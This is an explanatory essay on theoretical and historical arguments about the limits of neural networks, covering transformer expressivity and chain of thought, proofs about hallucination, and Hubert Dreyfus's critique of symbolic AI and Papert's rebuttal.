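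A cleverer method might avoid this growth. With two cups, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, so the task is parity, which two layers of gates can do. Three and four cups have more complicated shortcuts, but nobody has found one for five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, the class of tasks that circuits can do if each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log *n*. "Complete" means that any task in NC1 can be converted into tracking five objects, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its model of state tracking in general. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five or more cups in a shell game is also complete for NC1.

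If threshold circuits of fixed depth could track five cups for every *n*, they could do everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still had to treat this as a conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The theorem about transformers is proven, but the claim that they cannot track five cups also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

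### Writing the steps down

Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that their theorem does not apply to a transformer that reads its own output. A language model that writes a chain of thought runs through all its layers again for each new token. To track the cups, it can write BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. Each new line depends only on the line before it and one swap, so a few layers can easily compute it.

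A year later, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, the same two researchers found that how much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Growth in written steps | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0 | Only tasks in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most the tasks that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
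| Linear | 1,000 | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if it grows as *n*² | With all polynomial lengths allowed, exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

They could not name any reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey gives a tighter result that leaves such transformers inside TC0. A regular language is a task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading the input once. Parity needs two states, odd and even, while the cups need 120, one for each possible order. So a linear number of steps is enough for the cups, however many swaps there are.

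The proof of the polynomial result has a transformer simulate a Turing machine, which moves a head back and forth along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the head wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the head wrote when it was last there. This construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to how transformers normally rescale their activations.

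Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion for transformers with fixed precision. They showed that *T* written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates. They also trained transformers to combine permutations of five objects and to do two other tasks that seem to require many steps in a row. The transformers needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed a great many or failed completely.

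*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved, without relying on any conjecture, that from linear length upward, a chain that grows slightly faster lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve before. For example, some problems are solvable with a chain that grows as *n*^1.1 but not with one that grows as *n*. No fixed rule for the length of the chain is therefore enough for every problem.

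A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can carry out any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which includes nearly everything people use computers for. The obstacles are the computation needed to write so many tokens and the difficulty of learning to write the right ones. Some researchers still take the theory to show that the design itself is at fault. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, blames transformers' failures at exact reasoning on "fundamental architectural properties" and concludes that written steps offer only partial relief. This is too strong as a claim about what transformers can compute.

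### Thinking in dots

Written steps are slow because the model has to finish one token before it starts the next. Padding, which adds blank tokens such as dots after the input, is faster because the transformer can process them all in parallel. The extra tokens allow more computation but no additional sequential steps.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers padded with a polynomial number of blank tokens can do exactly the tasks in TC0, which are those that threshold circuits of fixed depth can do. A padded transformer therefore can't track five cups for every *n* unless TC0 equals NC1. It can track them if it may also repeat a block of its layers a number of times proportional to log *n*. This looped transformer needs far fewer sequential steps than a chain of thought.

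In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) obtained the same result about TC0 with a somewhat different model of the transformer. In their construction, the blank tokens stand for the gates of a circuit and the connections between them. They also tested the idea on parity by training small two-layer transformers.

In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Every gate in the first layer of the parity circuit needs all the bits, but only the last bit of a string can draw on the whole string. Blank tokens added after the string can each draw on all of it, so each one can compute one gate. London and Kanade's results fit this explanation. Without blank tokens, accuracy fell to chance by the time the strings were 100 bits long. When every token could draw on the whole string, accuracy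 was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and blank tokens worked better still.

However, London and Kanade helped these transformers during training by specifying which check each blank token should perform, such as whether the string contained at least seven ones. Transformers trained only on the final answer never did better than chance at any length tested.

### Tasks a transformer could do but doesn't learn

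Parity therefore illustrates the difference between expressivity and learnability. Some weights let a transformer compute it, but training does not find them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity. Hahn and Rofin showed that, for long strings, a transformer can be this sensitive to every bit only if its weights have very precise values. A small change to those weights ruins the result, so gradient descent is unlikely to settle on them.

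Long multiplication has the same problem. The last digit of 347 × 286 depends only on the 7 and the 6, but a digit in the middle depends on nearly all the digits of both numbers. Addition is much easier for transformers because each digit of a sum depends mainly on its own column and the carry from the neighbouring column.

Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. Without written steps, the transformers failed to generalise to new numbers. In a test on 10,000 pairs of 12-digit numbers, they made most of their mistakes in the middle of the answer, even when they got the digits at both ends right. With written steps, they succeeded at every length.

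Written steps help with parity too. After each bit, a transformer can write down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so each step depends only on the current bit and the previous step. Amiri and colleagues found that this works for strings of up to 500 bits. Training still succeeded when they kept only every third step, but not when the chain was much shorter than that.

### How short can a chain be?

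That result suggests that parity needs a chain whose length is roughly proportional to the length of the string. Amiri and colleagues proved this for transformers with hard attention. In this simplified design, each attention head, the part of a layer that picks out relevant tokens, draws on a single position at a time.

If such a transformer writes far fewer steps than there are bits, some bits can be set so that they capture the attention of every head at every step. The remaining bits then have no effect on anything the transformer writes, including its answer. But changing one of them changes the parity, so the transformer must be wrong about either the original string or the changed one. The argument resembles Minsky and Papert's proof, which also relied on bits that a machine's features did not cover.

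Similar proofs show that multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a network of one-way connections need chains whose length is at least proportional to the size of the problem. For multiplication, the school method takes about *n*² steps, while the best chain that Amiri and colleagues constructed takes about *n* log *n*. These bounds limit how much money can be saved by training models to reason more briefly. But they are proven only for hard attention and the most difficult inputs, and ordinary attention might do better. For instance, no polynomial number of dots is enough for parity with hard attention, while London and Kanade's more realistic transformers needed only one dot per bit.

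A chain can also fail because the model has learned to write correct ones only for short inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, using an idealised learner that sees every example up to some length and prefers simple solutions. They proved that if the chain uses a fixed set of symbols, the learner is guaranteed to succeed on longer inputs only for tasks in TC0. Chain of thought then loses the advantage that Merrill and Sabharwal had found, even though weights that would solve harder tasks still exist.

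Kraus and colleagues identify two causes. Transformers have trouble copying long strings exactly and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Both difficulties disappear if the chain gives each position its own label, which they call a signpost, and records changes rather than values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records that it changed from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, and from 0 to 1 again. The transformer can count two changes to 1 and one change away from it, which means the cell now contains 1, without knowing which entry came last.

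With enough signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine and continue correctly on longer inputs. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity and permutations did not generalise to longer problems without signposts, but did better with them. Adding signposts also improved the answers of existing language models, including one with 70 billion weights. The theorem requires more signposts for larger problems, while a real model has a fixed vocabulary. This may not matter much in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could label every position in a fairly long text.

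### Why the limits seldom stop a deployed model

The theorems about TC0 are asymptotic. They apply only once the input is long enough, and they don't specify that length. For the cups, it could be extremely long. London and Kanade cite a proof by Bingbin Liu and colleagues that transformers can do any task of this kind if their number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the input. If each round of combining swaps took four layers, a million swaps would need about 80 layers, and GPT-3 already had 96. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model of ordinary depth that tracks the cups through any series of swaps it is likely to be given.

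Training may still fail to produce such a model. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* reports that models that process both images and text consistently failed on videos of the game. In the same paper, a model with three billion weights struggled to learn the task when trained to give the answer directly. But the training used only 500 videos, so this is weak evidence about what more training could do.

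The theorems also concern exact answers that are right for every input. A model that is right 99% of the time does not contradict them, and that accuracy is good enough for many purposes. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that some problems are provably hard to solve even approximately. In the cups example, a nearly right answer is of little use.

The most important gap in these theorems, which Merrill and Sabharwal identified in 2022, is that they limit what a transformer can compute when it answers immediately. Most current chatbots write steps before they answer difficult questions, so the limit does not apply to them. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on documents that described 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, so some language models can track a thousand swaps. Five models solved at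 most one, which shows how easily a long chain of steps can go wrong.

Tools are more reliable. A model can write a short program that tracks the cups, and an ordinary computer can run it for a thousand steps without a mistake. In the same study, a language model read the individual events, which models usually do well, and exact computation combined them.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is true, and they stated its limits clearly. It shows that a fixed number of layers is not enough for some tasks, but it does not rule out language models doing long calculations. Within a few years, developers made such calculations possible by changing how the models answer while keeping the transformer. Models became much better at reasoning when they learned to use more steps, which addressed the limit the theorem had correctly identified.

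### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the much broader claim that no learning method, with or without transformers, could produce human-like intelligence in a realistic amount of time. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method she likes. She only has to find a program that behaves as a person might somewhat more often than chance.

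Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this is intractable, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Their proof starts from a problem that other theorists had already shown to be hard. The problem is to decide, given a supply of labelled examples, whether a short program predicts all the labels or no program of reasonable size predicts them better than chance. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could apply it to these examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys" of human thinking.

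Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The original problem is hard because the examples can come from any source, including one whose output is as hard to predict as a good cipher's. No method could work for every source, but Dr. Ingenia needs to learn from only one, human behaviour, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is that hard to predict. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which may be what makes a particular task learnable.

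Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The proof uses no fact about people, so the same reasoning would imply that no method can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of trucks better than chance, yet networks have done so for years. The mistake resembles reading Blum and Rivest's worst-case theorem as a forecast. Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that current systems do not think as people do, but their theorem gives no reason to believe it.

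### Must language models hallucinate?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable, defining it as any answer that differs from the correct one.

The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. It starts with a list of all the versions of a model that training could produce and a list of all possible questions. We then invent correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from what the first version says, the answer to the second differs from what the first two versions say, and so on. Every version then gets all but a limited number of the questions wrong. So for any language model, there is some imaginable world about which it is mostly mistaken.

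The proof is valid, but it applies to every computer program, including the one in a pocket calculator. A calculator gives wrong answers in a world where the correct answers have been chosen to contradict it, yet it is reliable at the sums people ask it to do. The theorem rules out a model that answers every question correctly in every possible world, which nobody needs. Its definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know" when a correct answer exists.

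In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative result about arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which a model cannot work out from anything else it knows. The result assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that statements to which it gives a probability of 30%, for example, are true about 30% of the time. Such a model must make up facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out.

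This applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues explained in 2025 that hallucination is not inevitable for language models in general, because a program that looked up answers in a list, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They attributed part of the problem to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give no points for "I don't know", while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning one. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that says so when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting points for confident mistakes.

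## Why did Hubert Dreyfus's argument against symbolic AI hold up?

In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to argue that symbolic AI, a rival approach to neural networks, would never capture ordinary common sense with its hand-written rules. He had no theorems to support this, but researchers tried for decades and did not succeed. He was much less reliable about what computers could do by other means.

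In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, found early success followed by unexpected trouble in every area of the field he looked at. Herbert Gelernter's program had proved school geometry theorems, but machines did not go on to prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, as Gelernter had expected in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with poor results. Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold from lead.

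### Four assumptions

Dreyfus wanted to know why the researchers stayed so confident. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to them:

1. **Biological:** the brain processes information with something like on/off switches, probably its neurons.
2. **Psychological:** the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, as a computer program does.
3. **Epistemological:** formal rules can express all knowledge, so a computer could reproduce any intelligent behaviour by following them, even if people don't follow them.
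4. **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which means the same in every situation.

Dreyfus left the biological assumption, that the brain works like a set of on/off switches, to brain scientists, whose evidence was already turning against it. Neurons seemed to carry information in their firing rates, which vary by degree. He added that even a brain made of switches might be wired like a perceptron, which would not support symbolic AI's reliance on written rules.

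The psychological assumption had some experimental support. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, then compared their reports with the steps of a program. They claimed to have completely explained one person's behaviour "with five exceptions". Dreyfus replied that Galileo could hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

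Dreyfus objected to the epistemological assumption by pointing out that a formula can describe a skill without explaining how anyone performs it. A cyclist keeps upright by steering along a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but few cyclists know this. The formula might be enough to build a machine that rides a bicycle, but Dreyfus's stronger examples come from language. In a conversation about promising authors, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense at once. A program with rules about what fits into a pig pen, a playpen or a fountain pen could not interpret the sentence, because an idea has no size. Its programmer could add a rule for this case, but a speaker could break that rule too and still be understood.

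Dreyfus thought the ontological assumption was the deepest. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and a million for very great intelligence. He told doubters to multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus objected that common sense is not made up of countable facts. To recognise a chair, a person has to understand how it relates to the shape of the human body, to tiredness and to the custom of having furniture, and none of these is a separate fact either.

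### A rule for every rule

Dreyfus's main argument is a regress, which he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule applies only in some situations, so a program needs a further rule for recognising those situations, and another for when to use that one. A knife matters for different reasons in a kitchen, a hospital and a fight. The program could look for plates to recognise a kitchen, but plates can turn up in a fight too, and whether they matter depends on what else is going on. Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always in a situation already, and their practical know-how makes some things stand out as relevant before they apply any rule.

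In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) illustrated this with a children's story from AI researcher Eugene Charniak's work. Penny and Janet go to the store to buy Jack birthday presents. Janet decides to get a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already owns.

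Suppose we try to write rules that let a program work out which kite goes back. We start with facts about birthdays, such as that guests bring presents, which they usually buy. These explain the shopping trip, but not which kite goes back. So we add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing. The program now picks the right kite, but it will also conclude that a child with one marble doesn't want another. So we list exceptions, such as marbles, cookies and dollar bills. Then we meet a child who has too many marbles, and the exceptions need exceptions. We also have to decide where to store the rule. It isn't specifically about birthdays or kites, so the program needs some other way to identify it as relevant without checking every fact it has stored.

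The regress does not prove that rules must fail, because in every program it stops at the hardware, which simply responds to its input. Dreyfus accepted this, so he had to claim that human life contains no basic signals with a fixed meaning, like the red spot that makes a baby herring gull try to feed. That is an empirical claim, and he admitted that his objections were plausible but "not necessarily convincing" to a committed opponent. His argument gave a good reason to expect that anyone who wrote down common sense would keep running into exceptions, but somebody had to try it to find out whether the exceptions would ever end.

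### Writing common sense down

Researchers first tried to avoid the common-sense problem by working on very small worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss toy blocks, and researchers hoped to enlarge such worlds and join them together. In 1973 Minsky proposed frames, which store what normally holds in a familiar situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, reviewed the results in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). By their account, neither approach solved the problem, and Winograd lost faith in the project. He later taught the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main inspirations, in his computer science course at Stanford.

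Symbolic AI had some successes. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, could diagnose blood diseases and analyse chemical measurements. Dreyfus argued that these systems worked because such narrow tasks require little common sense.

The most serious attempt to write common sense down was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand in a language based on formal logic. In 1986 Lenat thought the job might take about 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of rules and facts, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work. That total is more than ten times Minsky's figure for very great intelligence.

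Cyc also had trouble with context. It might contain both the statement that Dracula is a vampire and the statement that there are no vampires. Lenat's team dealt with such conflicts by dividing the knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", each of which holds under its own assumptions. This separates fiction from biology, but the program must then determine which microtheory a question belongs to, much as it would have to determine which kind of situation a knife is in.

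Companies and government agencies found uses for Cyc. But Lenat had hoped that by the mid-1990s it would contain enough knowledge to acquire the rest mostly from text, and it never reached that point. One project's failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible, and a defender could argue that Cyc needed another 2,000 person-years of work. Language models are stronger evidence against Lenat's approach, because they learned far more usable common sense from ordinary text without anyone writing it out as rules. In his last year, Lenat argued in a paper with Gary Marcus that Cyc's explicit reasoning could make language models more trustworthy, which would be a useful role for Cyc but a much smaller one than he had planned.

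### From ridicule to partial agreement

AI researchers did not take the criticism well. According to Dreyfus, participants at a 1966 RAND meeting called his report "sinister" and "hilariously funny". Newell was fairer in a later history of the field, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote. He correctly described the main objection as the claim that nobody can break down the context of human action into separate elements. He added that the published replies to Dreyfus had not addressed this objection and that AI researchers did not treat it as an issue.

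In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but by 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. In an interview that Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With* reprints, he complained that no computer knew you can pull something with a string but not push it. He conceded there that the problem was difficult, but he didn't accept Dreyfus's explanation for the difficulty. He called common sense "very tangible" and was still trying to work out what it consists of.

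### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, wrote the most detailed reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of knowing too little about programming to judge what was possible. Papert pointed out, for example, that Dreyfus had written as if a computer could search a long list only by checking the entries one by one. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can start in the middle, discard the wrong half and repeat, which finds one name among a million in about twenty steps. Papert complained more generally that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work.

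Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Even if the computers of the 1960s had failed at a task, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer could play.

Papert was right about chess. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that one program had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. *MacHack Attack* repeats the popular but inaccurate story that he said no program could beat a ten-year-old. In 1967 he played Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack VI and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur, but the program was stronger than a win over a rank amateur suggests. It earned a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player, according to the Computer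 History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005).

Dreyfus answered that he had only described the programs of 1965. That is true of the sentence his critics quoted, but he had also made a forecast. He argued in 1965 that a chess program that judges positions by rules of thumb would end up reasoning in a circle. To decide whether a piece is in danger, it has to consider the whole position, but its judgement of the position depends on which pieces are in danger. In 1972 he wrote that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving, which he thought was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts how Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so its judgement of any single position could be fairly rough.

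Dreyfus's 1972 book sorts intelligent activities by how far programs could get with them, which lets readers check his other expectations. The table leaves out rote tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | Program he thought possible | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and formal | Tic-tac-toe, reading a typed page | A fixed procedure | Computers do these easily |
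| Complex but formal | Chess, go, difficult theorems | Rules of thumb, with limited success | Computers beat the best players, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Not formal | Riddles, translating in context, recognising distorted patterns | None | Neural networks do all three |

These neural networks run on digital computers, but Dreyfus often treated the limits of hand-written rules as limits of the digital computer itself. In 1965 he wrote that progress on informal tasks would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Papert's point about capacity held up much better, because today's networks need vastly more computation than any machine of the 1960s could provide. More capacity did not make hand-written common sense work, because that approach was limited by what people could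 write down.

### Philosophy or observation?

Papert raised another objection, which affects how much credit Dreyfus's philosophy deserves. Dreyfus claimed that AI had a limit in principle, that it had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert noticed that this argument relied heavily on the claim about stagnation. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is, and Dreyfus placed it nearby mainly because progress seemed to have slowed.

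Dreyfus's success was only partly a success for a priori reasoning, and he more or less admitted this. He wrote that there was no way to determine in advance how closely clever programs might approximate human thinking, and he told doubters to compare the promises with the results. He had studied the programs and seen them fail, and he used philosophy to explain why.

Chess programs and common-sense programs both looked stuck in 1965, so observation alone would have been a poor guide to their future. Chess programs went on to improve enormously, but hand-written common sense did not. The regress argument helps to explain the difference. The rules of chess settle in advance everything that can matter, whereas almost any fact about children, shops or presents might turn out to be relevant in the story about the kite. Dreyfus drew this distinction himself, and he would have made better forecasts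 about chess if he had relied on it more. Papert was too optimistic about common sense when he denied that AI was stagnating and compared it to aviation, where engineers had stopped building whole aeroplanes and turned to specialised problems.

### What Dreyfus said about neural networks

Dreyfus knew that his argument against rules does not apply directly to a machine that learns from examples. In a 1972 footnote, he pointed out that a digital computer can simulate a network of neurons without containing any rules about the world, and that a sufficiently complex network might learn. In another footnote, he dismissed the excitement about perceptrons as a "first step fallacy", the belief that an early success shows the goal is within reach. Years earlier, he had compared this fallacy to climbing a tree to get to the moon.

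By 1988, backpropagation had revived neural network research. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this and thought it had vindicated Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, but they still had doubts, and wrote that neural networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried about generalisation. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern. The sequence 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. A network has to choose the continuation people would find reasonable. Its designer can rule out the unwanted patterns for one task, but the network is then relying on the designer's common sense, which won't carry over to other tasks. The brothers suggested that to generalise as people do, a network might need the brain's size, design and initial connections. If it was to learn from its own experience, it would also need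 human desires and emotions, and a body that can get hurt.

In 1992 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus illustrated the worry that a neural network can learn the wrong distinction. They told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The experiment may never have taken place, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. That year Hubert Dreyfus also reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction that criticised Cyc and expressed similar doubts about networks.

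In his 2007 paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus was more hopeful about the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a brain picks out what matters to an animal. But he concluded that a machine with human-like intelligence would also need a detailed model of a human body, with its needs, pleasures, pains and culture, and he doubted that anyone could build one. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, complains that Dreyfus became too receptive to neural networks, which in Sharkey's view reduce intelligence to electrical events. However, Dreyfus's later writings underestimated what neural networks would achieve.

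Dreyfus was right that networks might escape the problems of hand-written rules and that everything would depend on how they generalised. He was wrong that they would need a brain's structure, a brain's initial connections and a body. A transformer has none of these, yet it usually continues a story or a sequence in a way that people find sensible. This is probably because its training text contains an enormous number of examples of what people find sensible, a source of common sense that the Dreyfus brothers did not consider.

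### Do language models prove him right or wrong?

Language models are strong evidence for Dreyfus's view that common sense doesn't have to consist of explicit rules. They handle the kite story easily, although nobody gave them a rule about duplicate presents. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, argue that hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI are coming closer to disproving his claims about what computers can't do. That is fair to say of those claims, but it would count against his argument about rules only if the symbolic part supplied the common sense. In current systems, the neural network supplies it.

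Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that skilled behaviour may not rest on any inner representation of the world. The evidence for this is weaker. The Othello network, for example, used an internal representation of the board to choose its moves. Researchers may yet find something like rules inside language models too, which would mean that training had found rules people couldn't write down.

Dreyfus's view that intelligence needs a body and human concerns has held up badly. In 1972 he wrote that people organise their world through their bodies and needs, and that there was no reason to think a world organised this way "should be accessible by any other means". Yet a language model, which has never been hungry or tired, can explain why a guest who has walked all day might want a chair.

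A defender could reply that the model still depends on bodies indirectly, since people with bodies wrote the training text and human raters then rewarded the answers they liked. This is a reasonable account of where the model's common sense comes from, but a defender who gives it concedes that a machine can learn from human concerns without having any, and the claim that it couldn't was the one that mattered for building machines. Dreyfus could still insist that such a machine doesn't really understand chairs, which is the dispute over whether text can convey meaning. But when he wrote "None" in his table for programs that translate in context, he was making a claim about what machines could do.

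Physical skills are a separate matter, because a chatbot that can explain how to ride a bicycle still can't ride one without some kind of body. Dreyfus claimed that a machine would need a body much like ours, with similar needs and vulnerabilities, and the success of chatbots doesn't settle whether he was right.

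## Why did the failed arguments mislead?

Several critics of neural networks reached false conclusions despite having theorems or careful observations, whereas Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules without a theorem. Most of the critics' evidence has held up. The mistake was usually in what people inferred from it, and in some cases it was readers, rather than the critics, who drew the inference.

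| Argument | What it established | What people inferred | The step that failed | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | One trainable layer with small features cannot compute parity or connectedness | Networks with many layers are a dead end | Applying a theorem about a narrow class to all networks | The theorems, for the machines they describe |
| Training | No fast method fits every set of examples, if NP-complete problems have no fast solution | Large networks are impractical to train | Taking the worst case for the usual case | Some sets of examples defeat any fast method |
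| Overfitting | Capacity bounds guarantee nothing for very large networks | Such networks will fail on new cases | Taking the worst case for the usual case | Networks need a bias that suits the task |
| Systematicity | A network's design does not guarantee that it can recombine parts | Networks need built-in symbols to do so | Taking the way people do it as the only way | Ordinary training can leave gaps |
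| Grammar | Children rarely hear the sentences that reveal some rules | Machines need innate grammar too | Taking the way people do it as the only way | Networks need far more text than children do |
| Meaning | Text contains words but not the things they refer to | Chatbots will fail when a task requires understanding | Applying a limit on a bare model to a larger system | The dispute over the word "meaning" |
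| Causes | Observations alone leave some causal questions open | Machine learning cannot get beyond association | Applying a theorem about one kind of data to text, which also reports experiments | The theorem, where nobody has run the experiment |
| The wall | Models made blunders about common sense | Deep learning was near its limit | Taking a current failure as permanent | Doubts about reliability |
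| Transformer depth | A transformer that answers at once cannot do some long tasks, if a standard conjecture holds | Language models cannot work through long problems | Applying a limit on a bare model to a larger system | The limit on immediate answers |
| Hand-written rules (Dreyfus) | Rules for common sense kept needing exceptions | Neither written rules nor any digital computer will capture common sense | Applying a limit on one method to every digital computer | The case against hand-written common sense |

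The table simplifies, because some of these arguments went wrong in more than one way.

### Five faulty steps

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* is the clearest example of a narrow theorem applied too widely. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that the book "suggests much more than it actually demonstrates". Minsky and Papert guessed that many layers would not help, but the only multilayer design they discussed in that passage was the Gamba machine, roughly two layers of perceptrons. They had found no other that interested them, and one design was little evidence about multilayer networks in general.

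Optimists made the same kind of mistake. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that many AI researchers relied on Alan Turing's work on the Turing machine, which manipulates symbols and can carry out any computation. These researchers concluded that logic could capture all of intelligence. But a Turing machine's symbols are meaningless marks, such as zeros and ones, whereas symbolic AI used symbols that stood for facts about the world. A neural network running on an ordinary computer is also a pattern of zeros and ones, so Turing's result doesn't support either approach over the other.

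Blum and Rivest's theorem about training is the best example of a worst case mistaken for the usual one. According to Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, the theorem supports the conclusion that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect training to find them. This removes one reason for optimism but doesn't give a reason for pessimism. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan their rounds every day because a fairly short route is good enough. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note that even on exclusive-or, a single unit can get three of the four cases right.

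The Dreyfus brothers suggested that a network might need a humanlike body and emotions to generalise as people do, which treated the human way of generalising as the only way. Papert had warned against this kind of reasoning twenty years earlier. He wrote that we can't infer how a machine must work to get the same result as us from our impression of how our own minds work, or even learn much about our brains from it. His retina was a mosaic of separate receptors, but he saw no trace of them when he looked at a clear blue sky. The human way proves that at least one way exists, and it is fair to ask what a machine will use instead, but not knowing the answer is a poor reason to think there isn't one.

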